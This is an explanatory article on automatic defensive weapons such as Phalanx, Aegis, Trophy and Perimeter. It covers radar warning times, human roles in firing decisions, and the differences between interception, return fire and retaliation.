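# Automatic defensive weapons at borders and on ships, and the delegation of self-defence to software

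## Why some defences fire without waiting for a person

An automatic defence is a weapon system that, once its crew has switched it on, detects an attack and responds without a further human decision. Its usual job is interception, which means destroying or diverting the incoming weapon. Most automatic defences in service protect warships and military bases against missiles, shells and aircraft, and a few armed sensors stand on land borders. At sea, the case for automatic fire rests mostly on how little time there is to respond. A fast anti-ship missile flying just above the waves can hit a ship about half a minute after it first comes into radar view.

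### How much time a ship has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. A missile skimming the sea therefore stays out of sight until it clears the radar's horizon, at a distance of roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from the geometry of a sphere with four-thirds of the Earth's radius, a standard correction for the slight downward bending of radio waves in ordinary air. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the sum is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31.

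A taller mast adds only a little warning time. For a radar at 30 metres, the same calculation in RF Essentials (2026), an engineering reference site, gives 31.8 km, so ten more metres of mast add about 4 km, or less than five seconds against the faster missile. Unusual layers of warm and cold air can lengthen or shorten the horizon. The formula also gives only a geometric limit, and Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* lists the things that delay detection further: echoes from the sea surface, rain, jamming, and missile shapes that reflect little energy back to the radar.

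The crew loses some of those seconds to reaction time, the time from detecting a target to launching a missile at it (Ousborne, *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 1993). *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists published reaction times for short-range systems: 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 3 to 6 for the Russian Kashtan-M, and 4 to 5 for MANTIS, a German gun that protects bases on land. Many of these numbers come from manufacturers and trade websites, so they are probably best cases.

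Suppose the equipment takes six seconds to form a track (its record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity), work out a firing solution and launch an interceptor. The interceptor has to meet the missile far enough away that the debris does not hit the ship. Suppose that distance is at least 4.5 km and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
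| --- | --- | --- |
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| Missile's last 4.5 km, too close to use | −15 | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 | −5 |
| Track, firing solution and launch | −6 | −6 |
| Left for a person | 66 | 15 |

Fifteen seconds is enough time to press a button, and perhaps to glance at a second screen first, but it allows for only one shot. If the crew wants two seconds to check whether the first interceptor missed, and enough time to fire another, it must launch the first much earlier. That leaves a person about 57 seconds to react to the slower missile and less than one second to react to the faster one. With the ten-second reaction time that Boord and Hoffman use in their examples, a second shot at the faster missile is impossible.

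Navies can regain some of this time without automating anything, by using better sensors and faster interceptors. In Boord and Hoffman's textbook case, the radar picks up a missile at 56 km. An interceptor flying at the speed of sound meets it 26 km from the ship if the missile is equally fast, but only 11 km out if the missile flies at three times that speed. If the interceptor is the one flying three times as fast, they meet at 39 km. But attackers improve their missiles too, and they have good reason to send more than one. Ousborne noted that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could arrive together by adjusting thrust or flying through set waypoints. Boord and Hoffman treat missiles that arrive together from several directions as the worst case for the time available to the defender, partly because a launcher can usually fire only one interceptor at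 a time. A person who had to approve every shot would need to fit all the approvals into the same fifteen seconds.

The argument that there is too little time for a human decision is very strong for fast missiles and for groups of missiles, but much weaker for a single slow missile, when a trained crew has about a minute. It hardly applies to a person walking towards a border fence, who may be in plain view for several minutes, so armed sensors at borders need some other justification.

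### From detection to engagement

Ousborne divides the work of a ship's defences into detecting, controlling and engaging, and most descriptions follow that order with more steps inside it.

A single radar echo might come from a wave crest or a bird, so the computer waits for a consistent series of echoes before it opens a track. On older naval radars this took several seconds. Ousborne describes upgrades that would bring it under one second by sending an extra beam back towards a new contact instead of waiting for the antenna to come round again. Once the radar has found a target, it also has to keep detecting it. *How drones and hypersonic missiles are shaping naval radar design* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes an interviewee, Marceau, who says that if the radar loses a target for more than five seconds, it may never find it again.

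The system must next identify the object. Air defences usually do this crudely, by trajectory and velocity, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute. To reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, crews load in the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft, which marks out the zones where it is safe to fire. Longer-range missile defences often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one shows very little, since an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either. SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapon systems, the short-range guns and missiles that a ship uses against threats that get past its other defences.

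If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. A close-in system generally targets the most imminent one first, while a system that protects a city or a region estimates where each rocket will land and may let some fall on open ground. The system then engages the selected target, meaning that it aims, fires, checks whether the target is still coming, and either fires again or moves to the next one.

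On some ships, software carries out every step of the defence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the Phalanx close-in gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions the gun performs by itself. Most of the dispute about automatic defence concerns the step between selecting a target and firing at it.

### Who decides to fire

There are three ways to arrange that link. In the first, a person approves each engagement. BAE Systems, the British arms company, demonstrated a current version in 2026 on a 14-metre fast boat. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes one run in which the boat patrolled an area, picked out a simulated threat and chased it without help. On another, an operator judged the target to be a threat and authorised fire, and the software then aimed the gun and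 hit the target from about a kilometre away. The company says a former Royal Marine who worked the gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. The operator's decision was real but very narrow, because software did nearly everything before and after it.

In the second arrangement, usually called operator-supervised, a person monitors the weapon and can stop it. MANTIS is one example. Watts and Bode report that its operators study the air situation and decide whether to activate it; it then fires without further approval, but the operators can shut it down if it picks the wrong target.

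In the third, nobody can intervene in time. A landmine is the clearest example. Among ship defences, the Russian AK-630M gun may be another. Watts and Bode cite one description of it as needing no human supervision, but the same catalogue entry also says that an operator supervises it from a command centre. This conflict suggests that public sources cannot fully settle such questions.

Operators can switch many weapons between these arrangements. SIPRI found that air defences typically have one mode in which the operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only abort. As attacks get faster, the second arrangement becomes more like the third, because the supervisor has less time to abort. A supervisor can stop an engagement only during the veto window, which runs from when a person could understand the planned engagement until it is too late to stop it. If a system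 fires as soon as it is ready, the window before launch is at most the system's reaction time, three to six seconds on the published figures, minus the time the person needs to read the display. It is harder to determine whether people can do anything useful in that time.

SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, a person decided whether to fire and the software only gave advice. Another 49 could engage targets without direct human involvement, and most of these were built to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. SIPRI could not tell which group 31 others belonged to, and nearly all of the remaining 24 were unarmed.

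The faster the weapon, the earlier a person has to decide. Ousborne said in 1993 that crews should manage the system through "doctrine", meaning instructions set in advance, because they could not expect to react to the threat in real time. An officer who sets a speed limit, closes off a sector or turns on the automatic mode has made a decision about force without knowing what will later approach.

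### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

None of this requires AI. The common labels for the three arrangements (a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop) describe the person's role, not how sophisticated the software is. The same is true of the US military's definitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the most widely accepted definition of an autonomous weapon covers both purely mechanical devices and the most advanced AI.

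Automatic fire is much older than modern AI. SIPRI traces it to the Mark 56, an anti-aircraft system that Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed during the Second World War. On ships, the AK-630M and the British Sea Wolf missile entered service in 1979, according to Watts and Bode. The U.S. Navy tested Phalanx aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and first installed it on USS Coral Sea in 1980.

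These older systems apply rules that engineers wrote beforehand. Phalanx treats an object as a threat if it is getting closer, its predicted path leads to the ship, and its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. Anyone who knows the limits can work out in advance what will draw fire, as long as the radar measures correctly. But the rules ignore everything else about the object. Phalanx would treat a friendly jet as a threat if it flew on the same course and at the same speed as an incoming missile, and it would disregard a drone slower than the lower limit, however much explosive the drone carried.

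Slow drones have made that second gap more dangerous. Watts and Bode cite press reports that drones destroyed up to nine Pantsir-S1 systems, a Russian short-range air defence, in Libya in May 2020 alone. Lowering the minimum target speed would make a system respond to drones, but also to birds and light aircraft, so designers have looked for ways to recognise a target by its appearance. A sales manager at Thales, the French firm that makes the Crotale missile system, said that adding a thermal camera helps because it can show whether an object detected by radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy.

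A person or a program then has to interpret the picture. From the 1970s on, target recognition software did this by checking whether a signal matched any of a library of stored templates. Engineers train a classifier instead, by giving it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Given a new image, it returns something like "drone, 94 per cent", and a separate rule sets the score at which the weapon may fire. A classifier can make much finer distinctions than speed and heading allow. SIPRI gives the example of telling a tank from a school bus.

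It is harder to predict where a classifier will fail. Template matching was not robust, and SIPRI reports that its false detections rose sharply in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, but engineers could inspect the template. A classifier learns its rule from examples, and the rule is hard to work out from the resulting numbers, so the classifier's behaviour is uncertain when the input differs a lot from the training examples. Good military examples are scarce and often secret, which makes this worse. Testing can reduce the uncertainty if the classifier does not change afterwards. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in the field almost certainly could not pass the testing required before armed forces may lawfully use it.

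Learned recognition was still confined to experiments when SIPRI wrote in 2017, but it no longer is. CEPA, a policy institute, describes a growing number of weapons with onboard computer vision, including air defences. The US military has tested a gun turret called Edda, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*, and Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) concerns ships that already carry automatic defences. Many steps separate detecting a vessel from firing at it, but each relies on the track, so a wrong label at the start can reach the weapon.

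Other software not only recognises targets but also chooses the response. According to Russian media reports that Watts and Bode collected, an AI-enabled control system for Pantsir and the longer-range S-400 assesses the position and danger of each target, chooses a tactic, and assigns targets to batteries without waiting for analysis at a command post. If the reports are right, the system saves time, but predicting what one launcher will do requires knowing how the software assesses the whole battle.

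Fifteen seconds is very little time to consult a language model about an incoming missile. Language models may be more useful to a commander hours earlier, combining intelligence reports, orders and sensor logs into advice on whether to switch on the automatic mode and with what limits. There is demand for software that advises crews. Military Embedded Systems quotes a radar company's representative who wants naval radars to become "decision-support systems" for smaller crews. John Babick, writing in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* section in July 2026, is warier about AI aboard destroyers, and asks whether sailors will trust it enough to use it without giving up thinking for themselves. That worry is greater with a language model, because its answer can change with the wording of the question and there is no finite list of answers to test. An officer who accepts bad advice may use it to set the limits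 under which a gun later fires automatically.

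## Interception, return fire and retaliation

Responses to an attack can be distinguished by what they hit. Interception hits the incoming weapon, return fire hits the person, launcher or vehicle that sent it, and retaliation hits the adversary's other forces or territory. Return fire and retaliation are both forms of counterattack. Journalists often write "retaliation" when a tank shoots back at a man with a rocket launcher, which is return fire as defined here.

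| Act | What the software must know | Whom it endangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interception | An object is approaching and will hit something the system protects | People under the debris, and anyone aboard if the object is an aircraft |
| Return fire | Where the weapon came from, and whether the shooter is still there | The shooter and anyone nearby |
| Retaliation | Who sent the weapon, and on whose orders | Possibly whole units or cities |

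A radar measures an object's approach directly until the last moment, so later readings can correct a bad early estimate. The software has to reconstruct where the weapon came from, because the launch is already over. No sensor detects who ordered the attack. A militia may have fired without its sponsor's approval, or one state may have disguised its attack as another's, and governments can take weeks to find out.

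Errors also accumulate. Suppose the software has to answer four questions (is something approaching, where did it come from, who sent it, and on whose orders) and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, provided it got the earlier ones right. Interception needs only the first answer, so it goes wrong 5 per cent of the time. Return fire needs the first two and goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time, while retaliation needs all four and goes wrong about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The later questions are harder than the first, so the real gap between interception and retaliation is probably wider.

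Mistakes are also harder to undo as the response moves from interception to return fire and retaliation. A mistaken interception usually wastes an interceptor and scatters some debris. Mistaken return fire can kill people who did nothing, and the other side may respond to it as an attack, perhaps automatically.

### A tank that locates its attacker

The Israeli firm Rafael makes Trophy, an active protection system, or miniature missile defence for a single vehicle. According to Janes, it has four radar antennas around the turret and two rotating launchers. When the radar detects a threat, a launcher turns towards it and fires a plate of explosively formed projectiles, and a mechanical arm then loads another plate. Breaking Defense (2018) points out that the computer has to ignore bullets and birds landing on the turret. It also ignores rockets that pose no danger to the vehicle.

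A person could not intercept a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 metres away, because at 300 metres per second it arrives in half a second.

Trophy is in service and has seen a good deal of combat. Leonardo DRS (2023), Rafael's American partner, dates Trophy's first operational use to August 2009, while Janes gives 2011 for the Merkava Mk 4 tank. *DRS and Rafael Propose New Tank Active Protection System to Army* (2014) quotes a claim that Trophy defeated every one of dozens of threats in Gaza with no false engagements. The claim deserves some caution because the article covers the companies' offer to the US Army.

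Besides intercepting a rocket, Trophy calculates where it was fired from. Its radar tracks the rocket for part of the flight, and the computer extends that path backwards to the launch point. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System* lists as a selling point that the shooter's location goes immediately to the crew, to the battle management system (the network on which vehicles share targets), or to both. The 2014 article adds that Trophy makes "slew-to-cue" possible, in which a gun or sight turns to the calculated position without anyone steering it. Breaking Defense raised the possibility that the whole tank unit could fire back.

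Detection, interception and the search for the shooter are therefore automatic, and aiming can be too. The crew still decides whether to fire, and can first look through the sight to see whether the person in the window is a man with a launcher or a resident. Crews in other vehicles may have received only a position over the network, so they have less information. Automatic return fire would take very little additional engineering, since the gun already points at the target and needs only a firing signal.

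Backtracking works well here because an unguided rocket flies nearly straight. Janes reports that Rafael has since upgraded Trophy to stop drones, but a drone's path gives little indication of where its pilot is. Warships face the same problem with anti-ship missiles that fly through set waypoints, because these may not arrive from the direction of the launcher.

### Tracing a shell to its gun

Artillery units do something similar over much longer distances. A counter-battery radar detects a shell as it climbs, measures several points on its path, and uses them to calculate the full trajectory, allowing for gravity and air resistance. The trajectory shows both where the shell will land and where the gun is. Armies have used such radars for decades. The calculation is automatic, but the result ordinarily goes to a fire-direction centre, where a person decides whether to shoot.

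The calculated position can be slightly wrong, and it soon goes out of date. At 20 km, an error of 0.2 degrees in direction shifts it by 70 metres. Suppose the radar needs 15 seconds after the shot to produce a position, the answering guns need another 15 to aim, and their shells fly for a minute. The return fire then lands 90 seconds after the first shot, even with no time allowed for a human decision. By then, a truck-mounted gun that takes 30 seconds to pack up and drives away at 30 km/h is 500 metres from the spot. Automating the decision would help a battery hit guns that are slower to leave, but the flight time of the shells limits the gain.

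The radar also doesn't show what is around the gun. If a gun crew fires from beside a school and drives off, even perfectly accurate return fire lands beside the school. Whether the harm to the school would be proportionate to the military gain is partly a legal question, and the shell's trajectory provides none of the facts needed to answer it.

### When the incoming object has a crew

Interception can also kill people who are not attacking anyone. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile.

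Hostile aircraft are also hard to classify. If a pilot dives at a ship intending to crash into it, the aircraft is the weapon, and destroying it is interception. If the pilot has already released a missile, the aircraft is the launcher, and shooting it down is return fire. A pilot who is approaching but has released nothing might attack or turn away, so the decision to fire depends on judging the pilot's intent, which cannot be determined from the Phalanx gun's rules on course and speed.

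Some weapons in service could mistake a crewed vehicle for their intended target, and some of these can fire automatically. The claim that interception endangers only objects is safest when the system cannot make this mistake. It is reasonable for a tank's defence against rocket-propelled grenades but weak for a long-range air defence.

Defenders can also fail to fire when they should. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. A one-way attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody launched an interceptor. The attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. It can be hard to tell whether an approaching object is an attack, even though this is the easiest of the four questions.

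### MonsterMind

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would have scanned internet traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks, and could have fired back at foreign attackers without human involvement.

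On detecting an attack, MonsterMind would have blocked it from entering the country and then fired back. The *Wired* passage quoted by Statewatch calls the blocking a "kill". Blocking is the network version of interception, and it is fairly mild because engineers can unblock legitimate traffic once they notice the mistake. Firing back is much riskier. SecurityWeek reports that it troubled Snowden because attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent third countries.

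If an attacker takes over a clinic's server abroad and works from there, the software may correctly locate the immediate source of the hostile traffic, but its return fire disables the clinic. A shell's path can be traced back to the gun that fired it, whereas the last computer in a network chain may belong to another victim. Finding the computer before it often requires that victim's records and might take an investigator days. If a government treated the first address it traced as proof that the country hosting it was responsible, it could retaliate against the wrong state.

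It is unclear whether the NSA ever built MonsterMind. A second *Wired* article, reproduced on the Infowarrior mailing list, says that the programme may not exist and that Snowden knew of it as something being worked on when he left his job. It also compares MonsterMind with Plan X, a five-year, $110 million programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One aim of Plan X was a system that could detect threats and launch pre-programmed responses autonomously. MonsterMind is best treated as a proposal that may have reached development. The public evidence that it exists is mainly Snowden's account and leaked documents that *Wired* reviewed.

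### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, so that it could still launch its nuclear missiles after an American strike had killed its leaders. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials corroborated key details. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes these steps:

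1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending a radio bunker part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Equipment at the bunker monitors two things: nuclear explosions nearby, and a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, it assembles a launch order and transmits it to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets take off automatically and fly for about half an hour, broadcasting orders to the nuclear missiles below.
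5. Those missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviets tested the relay on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar range passed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards a test area in Kamchatka.

Blair adds that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The main question is whether that team could refuse, and the witnesses disagree about whether anyone was needed at all. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a December 1992 interview in which Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets, and that nobody needed to push a button. When asked about accidental triggering, he replied that the system was off and was for use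 only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, gave a different account. According to Hines and colleagues, he said that two senior officials had approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, evidently then chief of the General Staff, had rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said that Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it. Both records are summaries the interviewers wrote from notes. The two men's accounts of the trigger contradict each other, but both men could be right about the command rockets, which the 1984 test had already demonstrated.

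Later accounts fit Surikov's better. A West Hawaii Today (2012) column about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, calls the system "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), said in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) that Perimeter passed the ability to launch to a junior official in a bunker. A Daily Kos (2009) interview describes three or four duty officers who had to check three conditions before launching.

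When Perimeter entered service, it most likely required human action at two points. The General Staff had to activate it, and a few officers in a bunker had to act before the command rockets could launch. Sensors detected the explosions automatically, and the missiles launched automatically once the rockets were in the air. The officers were a real safeguard but probably a fragile one, because underground, with communications with Moscow cut and the instruments showing nuclear explosions, they would have had little independent evidence to doubt the system. RAND, the US research institute, treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

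Perimeter's designers automated it in case nobody was left alive to decide on retaliation, whereas navies automate their guns because people have too little time to react. By Korobushin's figures, satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact and radar would confirm it at about 14 minutes. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so the leadership would have more than ten minutes to decide. The United States relied more on people to deal with the same danger. According to Blair, it gave military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation under similar conditions, such as losing contact with national leaders and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

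### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for the whole United States. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026), its director, General Michael Guetlein, put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

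Golden Dome's planners want automation because a large attack would require so many decisions. Sensors might detect hundreds of launches, some of which might be decoys or debris, and several interceptors might be able to reach each missile. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that nobody could approve each shot in the seconds available. Industry-day slides obtained by Defense One (2025) included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further and said that command and control must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

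Guetlein wants operators to be able to set the level of automation anywhere "from none to fully automated", he said in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. In September he added that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as the threat grew. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, object that this leaves open who changes the setting and what happens if an adversary learns how to provoke the change. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, as in Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human approval. That is a useful precedent for writing the rules, but a mistake there does less harm because a false siren only sends people to shelters.

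Parts of Golden Dome are now in testing. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", though few details are public. The Pentagon aims for a first operational capability by summer 2028. The space-based interceptors are further behind. Twelve companies have contracts for prototypes, and only the first of the competition's four stages, which covered designs and component tests, is complete.

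Most of this is interception, but some of it is borderline. A space-based interceptor would hit a missile while its engine was still burning, probably over or near the country that launched it. The missile's destination would not yet be certain, so the software would have to rely more on where it came from and what type it appeared to be. The White House's *Executive Order 14186* (2025) also calls for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". Destroying a missile before launch is not interception, return fire or retaliation, because there has been no attack. To trigger such a strike, software would have to predict that another government was going to order a launch. In his August remarks, Guetlein spoke of picking the best weapon for each threat but did not say whether the adjustable automation would extend to prelaunch strikes.

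Automatic interception arguably also makes automatic retaliation less necessary. Guetlein told the Senate that the shield would "expand decision space", and a president who expects interceptors to stop the first missiles has less reason to hurry a nuclear reply. The first phase of Golden Dome focuses partly on deterring a strike aimed at killing US leaders, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such a strike. Interception is a much safer defence if it works, although an adversary may respond by building more missiles.

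### How close counterattack is to automatic

Software already handles most of the steps in returning fire from tanks and artillery. It finds the shooter, passes on the position and in some cases can turn the gun. Armies could automate the last step, firing, with little new technology, and tank crews have a reason to want this, since an attacker who misses may fire again. Armed sentry guns at borders have an even simpler task, because they target people directly and don't need to trace incoming fire.

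Perimeter came closest to making nuclear retaliation automatic, but the best evidence suggests that officers still had to act. Faster missiles alone give a government little reason to remove those officers, as long as it has minutes to decide and somebody survives to do so. Cyberattacks are more worrying because they can arrive as fast as anything a ship has to stop, which creates pressure to respond automatically. The evidence of who sent them is also weaker than for a rocket or a shell.

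## How warships defend themselves automatically

Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, is the best documented weapon that intercepts missiles automatically. It stands on deck under a white dome, has its own computer and two radars, and needs little from the ship beyond power, cooling water and the ship's heading. The gun can still fire if the ship's central combat system fails, and an official quoted in Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) counts this independence as a main advantage.

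### One Phalanx engagement

The upper radar searches for targets. It turns 90 times a minute, so a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers about 200 metres between sweeps. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, the radar first detects a target at about 10 nautical miles. The computer then starts tracking the object and tests its course and speed. The course test includes checking whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, so an object can count as a threat before it heads straight for the ship.

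If the track passes, the lower radar locks on and the gun waits for the target to come within range.

| Distance from the ship | What Phalanx does | Seconds to impact at 300 m/s | Seconds to impact at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 nautical miles | Opens a track | 62 | 21 |
| 5 nautical miles | Locks on | 31 | 10 |
| 2 nautical miles | Opens fire | 12 | 4 |

Current versions fire 75 rounds a second. The rounds are solid tungsten or depleted uranium, with no explosive. They destroy a missile by setting off its warhead or by damaging its body so badly that the air rushing past tears it apart.

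While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it. If the rounds are passing two metres to the left of a missile 1,500 metres away, the gun has to turn right by about 0.08 of a degree. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target. If so, that accuracy comes from the initial aim, because the third round leaves the barrel within a twentieth of a second of the first, too soon for any correction.

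Most of the useful hits probably come very late in a missile's approach. NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres for one common type of round. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in less than two. Wreckage from a fast missile hit at that range may still reach the ship.

The computer counts the missile as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target or stops firing. The system can process up to six threats at a time, but a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only 21 seconds of continuous fire.

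### What a Phalanx crew decides

The crew makes most of its decisions before any missile appears, when it loads the gun, sets the speed limits and chooses the mode. A US Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the gun carries out the whole engagement. In manual mode, it does everything up to the shot, then displays "recommend fire" and waits for an operator to fire.

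An operator in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, can also override the gun and break off an engagement. The operator has more time to do this than the gun's quick reactions would suggest, because Phalanx has to wait for its target to come within range. The time between lock-on and the first shot is 19 seconds for the slower missile in the table and about six seconds for the faster one.

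The crew can also leave the gun in standby, where it won't fire at all. This is the safest setting in peacetime, but it leaves the ship without the gun's protection in an attack. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby. Automatic mode can also be dangerous. In 1991 a Phalanx on another frigate fired at a cloud of decoys and hit a friendly battleship.

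### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Phalanx defends one ship at very short range. Aegis is the central combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects their main radar to their missiles and other weapons. The Navy first fielded it in 1983. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that Aegis grew out of the Cold War need to protect aircraft carriers from large raids of Soviet anti-ship missiles.

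Much of what is public about how crews use its automatic modes comes from Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*. He visited the Navy's Aegis training centre and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Aegis has four settings for firing:

| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Displays the tracks | Directs the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision |
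| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Must still act before it fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can stop it |

The names are a little misleading, since Auto SM still needs a person to fire. Only Auto-Special is operator-supervised.

A ship's officers write "doctrine statements", each of which sets how Aegis treats a particular kind of track. Real statements are secret, but an invented one might cover any object that is approaching the ship below an altitude of 50 metres, travelling faster than 250 metres per second and not answering the IFF query. The captain might attach Auto-Special to that statement, and Auto SM to another that covers aircraft. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification, also describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions.

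Starting months before a ship sails, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the planned missions and the intelligence on the region, and recommends statements for the captain to approve. Some statements are for ordinary conditions, when the crew has time to look at each threat, and others are for saturation, when attackers arrive faster than people can deal with them. Galluch said he would group the saturation statements so that one button activated them all.

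Statements can overlap, which is probably the weak point of such a flexible system. Ten statements that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, far more than any crew can rehearse. Galluch dealt with this by fixing the packages in advance and testing how the statements inside each one interact. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew tests the packages again against real traffic to see whether the system would fire on anything in peacetime.

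The crew can do this safely because of the Fire Inhibit Switch, which is operated with a key. When the key is out or turned to red, no current can reach the weapons, whatever commands the software sends. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live.

Only the captain may activate doctrine, unless a written order gives that authority to the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the combat information centre. Scharre contrasts this with the Patriot batteries of 2003, whose crews chose among a few modes that engineers had written years earlier. An Aegis captain has at least approved the rules the computer applies, though without knowing what will meet their conditions.

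Galluch's sailors showed Scharre each setting against a simulated target. In manual, they launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took "a handful of heartbeats". A crew working manually could therefore probably deal with a single missile at 300 metres per second, which takes about 90 seconds to reach the ship from the radar horizon. The crew would be too slow for one at 900 metres per second, which takes 31 seconds.

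Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key on red until Galluch gave the order, and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In the final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. This is good evidence that a person can stop Aegis at several points, but the demonstration involved only one expected target at a time and was run by the man in charge of the training. In a saturation attack, the officer would have to leave the key on green, because turning it back to red would stop the whole defence.

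Galluch said he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active. He thought manual control worked for one or two threats, but he worried about the day when a watch of ten or twelve people would also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats as cruise missiles came in from several angles.

### Choosing between guns, missiles and decoys

Many US warships without Aegis use the Ship Self-Defense System, which connects sensors and weapons that the Navy bought separately. The system makes them work together but, according to the Navy training text, does not improve any of them individually.

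The software first combines the sensors' detections into a single track for each object, so that one missile doesn't appear as three. For example, one radar may have the missile's position, a receiver may have picked up the missile's own radar, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may have received no reply. The software then ranks the threats and matches each one to the ship's available defences: the Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM), a short-range interceptor; the Phalanx gun; jamming; and launchers that fire decoys such as chaff, clouds of metal strips that look like a ship on radar.

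Without coordination, a ship's interceptors, guns and decoys can interfere with each other. An interceptor may be wasted on a missile that is already turning towards a decoy, and a gun can misidentify chaff as a target. The software can also use weapons together, for instance by launching a decoy while an interceptor is in flight, in case the interceptor misses.

The crew can set the system to display "recommend engage" and wait, or to fire, jam and launch decoys by itself. It makes sense to automate the decoys before the guns, because launching chaff at an airliner by mistake probably wouldn't harm the passengers.

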